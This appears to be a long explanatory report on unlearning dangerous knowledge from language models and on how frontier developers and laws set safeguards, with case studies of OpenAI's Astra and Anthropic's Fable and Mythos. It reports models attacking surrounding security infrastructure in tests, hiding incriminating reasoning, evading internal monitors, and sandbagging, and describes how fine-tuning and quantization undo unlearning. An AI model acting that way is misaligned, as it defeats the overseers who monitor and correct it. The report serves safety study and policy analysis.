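F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

R = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set.

For each token t, h(t) is the long list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is that state before unlearning. The double bars denote the distance between two states. The direction u is random, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

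Suppose the internal state for a dangerous token were just two numbers, (3, 4). If u is (1, 0) and c is 10, the target is (10, 0) and the token adds (3 − 10)² + (4 − 0)² = 65 to the forget term. Training moves the state toward (10, 0). Every token in the forget set has this target, so the later layers receive almost the same meaningless signal whatever the dangerous text is about. The retain term keeps the states for ordinary text where they were.

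RMU's success depends heavily on its settings. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained ability into one score and found that RMU hardly changed that score on three of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their own variant did better on three of the models but scored zero on the fourth. After Jin and colleagues searched for good settings, RMU cut Qwen3.5's score on dangerous biology from 83.2% to 44.1% without lowering its MMLU score.

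### How the knowledge comes back

That improvement didn't last. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life sciences removed, and its score on dangerous biology rose to 78.3%. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own work could therefore restore the knowledge by accident, and an attacker wouldn't need any dangerous documents to do the same.

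Compressing a model can restore removed knowledge without any training. To save memory, people who run open-weight models often round each parameter to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models treated with unlearning methods that also protect useful knowledge retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed before this rounding and 83% after it.

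Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Forgetting That Sticks* why rounding a model's parameters can undo unlearning. Unlearning spreads its changes over billions of parameters, so each one moves very little. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they estimate that a method that protects useful knowledge can change each parameter by only about 0.0000022 on average. The narrowest gap between rounded values is about 0.00084, some 380 times larger. If the parameters are spread evenly between the rounded values, unlearning would change the rounded value of only about one in 380.

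The effect was much smaller when Sadhu and colleagues tested it on WMDP's biology questions, where compression raised the scores of unlearned models by at most about 7 percentage points. They then built a method that changes about 3% of the parameters and enlarges each change until it survives rounding. With it, compression lowered the score on dangerous questions by another 4 points. The method protects against rounding, but an attacker could still fine-tune the model.

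### Moving knowledge into removable parts

Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, is designed to gather the dangerous knowledge in one place and then remove it. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on.

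REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from those the router picks more often for dangerous text than for ordinary text. In further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts, while ordinary text changes only the original ones, with the new experts switched off. Extra penalties teach the router to send dangerous text to the new experts. Because dangerous text no longer changes the original experts, their dangerous knowledge fades. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest.

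Deleting experts from Qwen3.5 reduced its dangerous biology score to 32.4%. Putting them back raised it to 80.8%, so they evidently held most of the knowledge. A developer could therefore keep the full model for authorized researchers and publish the reduced one.

Jin and colleagues put the REX model through the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning as the others. In their main test, they cut out the removable experts only after the fine-tuning. This order suits a developer that does all the fine-tuning before release. Someone who downloads the public model can only fine-tune what is left without those experts, and Jin and colleagues tested that case separately.

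| Version of Qwen3.5 | Dangerous biology, before fine-tuning | After 250 million tokens | Share still removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | none |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 8% |
| REX, experts cut out after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 69% |
| REX, experts cut out before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 35% |

The last row is the relevant one for an open-weight release. Cutting out the experts without the final round of RMU left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, almost exactly where the public version ended up after fine-tuning. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, with 64.3% and 64.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step in these two models and left only the effect of the deletion. In the third model, Gemma 4, more of the removal survived. The fine-tuning in these tests used no dangerous text, so a deliberate attacker would probably recover more.

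### What else disappears

Removing dangerous knowledge can damage a model's knowledge of related subjects without lowering its average score much. REX lowered Intern-S2's MMLU score only from 85.0% to 81.0%. But on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, the REX version scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version given only the RMU step. On all other subjects, the two versions were within about a point of each other. People working in a hospital or a biology department would notice the difference even if most users didn't.

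In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how such damage spreads. They made 100 forget sets, each with 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics, and unlearned each set separately from two models using three methods. With gradient ascent on a Llama model, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its earlier value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on different topics. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. The two gentler methods did much less damage, but it was also generally smaller on texts less related to the forget set.

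The researchers then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. They measured it as leakage, the loss on other text relative to the loss on the forget set:

leakage = log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on other text) / log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on the forget set).

A leakage of 0 means that the model got worse only on the forget set, and 1 means that it got equally worse on the other text. The average figures for Llama give a leakage of about 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on different topics.

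The prediction uses 80 measurements of the two texts, including their length, variety and similarity in meaning. A simple statistical model learns from earlier unlearning runs how these relate to leakage. The most useful predictor was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the other text, with more leakage when they were closer. On a topic absent from the training data, the best version for each language model and unlearning method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in leakage.

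*PreUnlearn* could help a developer choose between several forget sets, or decide where the retain set needs more text. How well it ranks the risks is less certain, because the paper reports rank correlations as high as 0.93 but only 0.54 to 0.59 for the full predictor in a separate comparison on Llama. Su and colleagues didn't test RMU or dangerous material. A developer would also need results from dozens of unlearning runs to train the predictor before using it. The general pattern is still a warning for biology, where vaccine research and dangerous virology are close in meaning.

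### Cost, durability and harm compared

The experiments used different models, subjects and attacks, so their numbers support only a rough comparison.

| Approach | Cost | Durability on open-weight models | Harm to useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | new model needed; filter took under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance* | withstood 305 million tokens of threat-related fine-tuning | none visible on general tests |
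| Token filtering | new model needed; labels for every token | took 13 times as much fine-tuning as RMU to undo, in medicine | slight loss in biology |
| Filtering and suppression | new model needed; one extra step in 50 | took 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, but only 2.09 million tokens | somewhat more loss in biology than filtering alone |
| RMU | short training run on a finished model | mostly undone by ordinary fine-tuning | little with good settings |
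| REX | several training stages; only for mixture-of-experts models | about 40% of the removal survived ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen3.5 | large loss in biology and health |

Filtering has the best evidence for a model that anyone will be able to download. But the developer has to choose it before training, and if the filter makes a mistake, the developer must either accept the result or train again. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model regains most of the missing knowledge early in retraining. A developer could therefore restore that knowledge in a restricted version for trusted users at a reasonable cost, while an outsider would have to spend more. RMU needs so little compute that a developer can try it on any finished model, but shouldn't count on it once the parameters are public.

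Most of this evidence concerns recall of facts in biology and medicine. REX kept Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions close to chance, at 27.3%, even after fine-tuning, but those questions also test knowledge rather than the ability to break into a system. Finding a new flaw in a browser depends largely on general skill at reading and writing code, and a developer can't filter that skill out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

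## How do the findings decide which safeguards are applied?

A developer that can't remove a dangerous capability from a model can still control how people use the model. It can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with classifiers, reserve the riskiest uses for vetted customers, protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft, or delay the release. The right choice depends on how sure the developer is that the model has the capability, whether the developer can separate that capability from useful ones, whether outsiders will be able to download the weights, and who needs the capability for legitimate work.

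### From a finding to a safeguard

After testing, a developer may have found the capability, have good evidence that the model lacks it, or be unable to rule it out. Uncertainty is common with strong models, because a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. To get good evidence that a model lacks a capability, a developer must make a serious attempt to draw it out, as OpenAI did with its worst-case training of gpt-oss. A developer that can't rule a capability out should usually choose safeguards as if the model had it, then use further tests to decide whether to loosen them.

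The developer also has to work out how much useful knowledge the model would lose along with the dangerous part. Filtering is reasonable for a narrow set of facts about a few pathogens, but filtering out skill at attacking software would remove too much useful knowledge, so the developer has to leave that skill in the model and restrict its use.

Most restrictions on use stop working once outsiders have the weights, because classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers and light fine-tuning removes refusals. Theft would have the same effect as an open release, so a developer that relies on classifiers also needs strong security for the weights.

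Legitimate demand for help varies widely between subjects. Few people outside specialist laboratories need detailed help with engineering viruses, but many security engineers need help finding flaws in software, and refusing all of them would leave some flaws unfixed. Vetted access lets a developer help such users without offering the same help to everyone.

The matches in this table follow from the evidence on each measure, not from any one company's rules.

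| Finding | If the developer keeps the weights | If anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence that the capability is absent | ordinary refusal training; new tests after further training | release, provided the tests included fine-tuning |
| Capability not ruled out | refusal training, classifiers and weight security, as if it were present | delay while testing continues |
| Present, and separable from useful knowledge | classifiers, with unlearning as an extra layer; filtering for the next model; a fuller version for vetted researchers | filtering before training; unlearning alone is not enough |
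| Present, and inseparable from useful skills | refusal training, classifiers, vetted access and strong weight security | no release, or a less capable model |
| Present, and dangerous even inside the company | isolation and monitoring; a pause in training until these work | no release |

Safeguards also change as a model moves toward release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated test environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use the model. Protection against misuse by the public comes with external release.

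### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the Critical level if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

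OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached a given capability level. Staff send the scores, and any doubts about them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached that level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. The group also considers how sound the tests are, so a score alone doesn't determine its decision.

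Another report then lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how well they work. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model may be sandbagging, the framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

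### Anthropic's written arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on preset scores. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

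Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In the report, it explains how the model's capabilities and safeguards support its estimate of the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. This approach lets Anthropic consider evidence that a fixed cutoff would miss, but it makes the outcome harder for outsiders to predict or check.

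The threshold for automated AI research is the closest to being numerical. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, if automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. In the policy's example, developers normally gain a factor of 9 in a year, from three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

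Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the decision rested on expected future models and the overall pace of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the announcement, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because a forecast can trigger the threshold before any released model does.

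The effect of the decision is less clear. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model that crosses this threshold. But the November decision was about the company's progress, so the requirement may not apply until Anthropic decides that a particular model qualifies.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels to give itself time to respond. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level itself.

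Such a margin is useful only if developers can predict how quickly a model will improve. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In a 2024 review of its compliance, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not built its tests in one subject around that buffer, because it couldn't make confident predictions with its methods. It had relied on rough estimates instead.

### What the law requires

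The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to define levels of risk partly by capability, and to test models during development as well as before release. Their elicitation must match what likely misusers could achieve and reduce the chance that sandbagging goes unnoticed. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

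Testing continues after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* states that, under the EU rules, OpenAI will review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The company must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain the role of outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe a test or a passing score.

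Company policies can set a much higher threshold for harm than the law does. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law could therefore require an assessment of a danger that OpenAI's thresholds don't cover. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it acknowledges that the two sets of definitions may differ.

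### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI began tightening its security before it knew how capable Astra was. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which did not involve Astra, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

On August 7, after several days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It took these steps before it had finished measuring the capability. It had never rated an earlier model above High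 in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The new monitoring system checked the model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff received a top-priority alert and couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false, they had to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

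OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, citing the model's attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to open that work to more defenders through an access program called Daybreak Blue. The model would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky.

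Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations.

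OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

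Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. The April 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the same text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and in mid-August it still described the update as future work. By then it had published new security requirements, which could count as specifying the standard, but it developed much of that standard after it had a model that might need it.

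### One model as Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. It also planned a separate program for biologists.

| Version | Users | Cybersecurity blocks | Biology and chemistry blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | general public | on | on |
| Mythos 5 | selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | off | on |
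| Planned biology access | selected life scientists | on | off |

Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on its answers. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests entirely, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but this test didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers.

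Anthropic separately tested its safeguards for universal jailbreaks. Participants in an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding one, but the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before attackers use them widely. It also keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

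Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed the threshold for known biological weapons but not CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Its policy calls for CB-2 protections that are at least as strong as those for known weapons and cover a wider range of requests. Anthropic had already widened its blocks with Fable 5, from a narrow set of weapons questions to most biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research and about the model's growing ability to do real scientific work.

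The dispute over CB-2 therefore affected Fable's public safeguards less than the formal verdict might suggest. It matters more for security against theft, because at CB-2 Anthropic recommends that the industry use protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, although cybersecurity was the main reason for giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A developer can impose strict safeguards without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no published standard for judging the decision.

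### When precaution replaces exact measurement

OpenAI has often acted before it had conclusive evidence. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). By December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk.

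A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Let p be the probability that a model is over a threshold, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. The developer should apply them if

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If the loss that safeguards would prevent is 20 times their cost, a 5% chance that the model has the harmful capability is enough to justify them. Once the developer has applied them, whether that chance is 30% or 90% makes little difference to the decision. This is partly why OpenAI can consider retiring biology tests that help to identify High capability, now that it treats its strongest models as High by default.

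More accurate tests are most valuable at the next threshold, where a wrong decision can have worse consequences. Suppose the loss there is twice as large, but the safeguards cost ten times as much because the developer has to stop training. The probability required to justify the safeguards rises from 5% to 25%. An estimate of 10% to 40% would have been enough at the lower threshold, since the whole range is above 5%, but it can't settle the decision at the higher one, since the range includes 25%. OpenAI's preliminary tests for Critical biological capability are weak evidence for such an expensive decision.

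A developer can prepare for the next threshold without declaring that a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to be confident of this. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on assessments it considered too subjective.

Precautionary safeguards may also deny legitimate users access because of a capability that the model doesn't have, and the developer then has less reason to collect the evidence that would justify restoring access. A developer would reduce this problem by publishing which result would allow it to loosen a safeguard.

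### Criticisms and the companies' replies

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether the evidence justifies a release from which the company may profit. Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough. For now, the policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at Anthropic, can also request a review. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary measures.

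OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot addresses doubts about those areas more than doubts about dangerous-capability scores. Outside groups such as SecureBio and Irregular had tested Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI still decided what level the results implied.

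Another criticism is that companies can change the rules. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through usage rules, monitoring and work on public policy. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

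Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026, the month before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying the new wording better matched the threat. The timing shows why outsiders might want an independent body to approve such changes, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic adjusted the threshold to suit its models. The company publishes marked-up versions of its revisions, so readers can at least see what it changed.

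In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation methods out of some tests. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. A critic could reply that the company had relaxed a rule after breaking it.

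The frameworks can also be too vague to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it must be that its safeguards are sufficient, and that it hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to answer the second objection in practice because of Astra, but its standard for reducing risk, "sufficiently minimize", still leaves a great deal to judgment.

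Both companies allow competition to affect their safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must establish that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These conditions make it less likely that either company will suddenly abandon its safeguards, but several developers could still lower their standards in response to one another.
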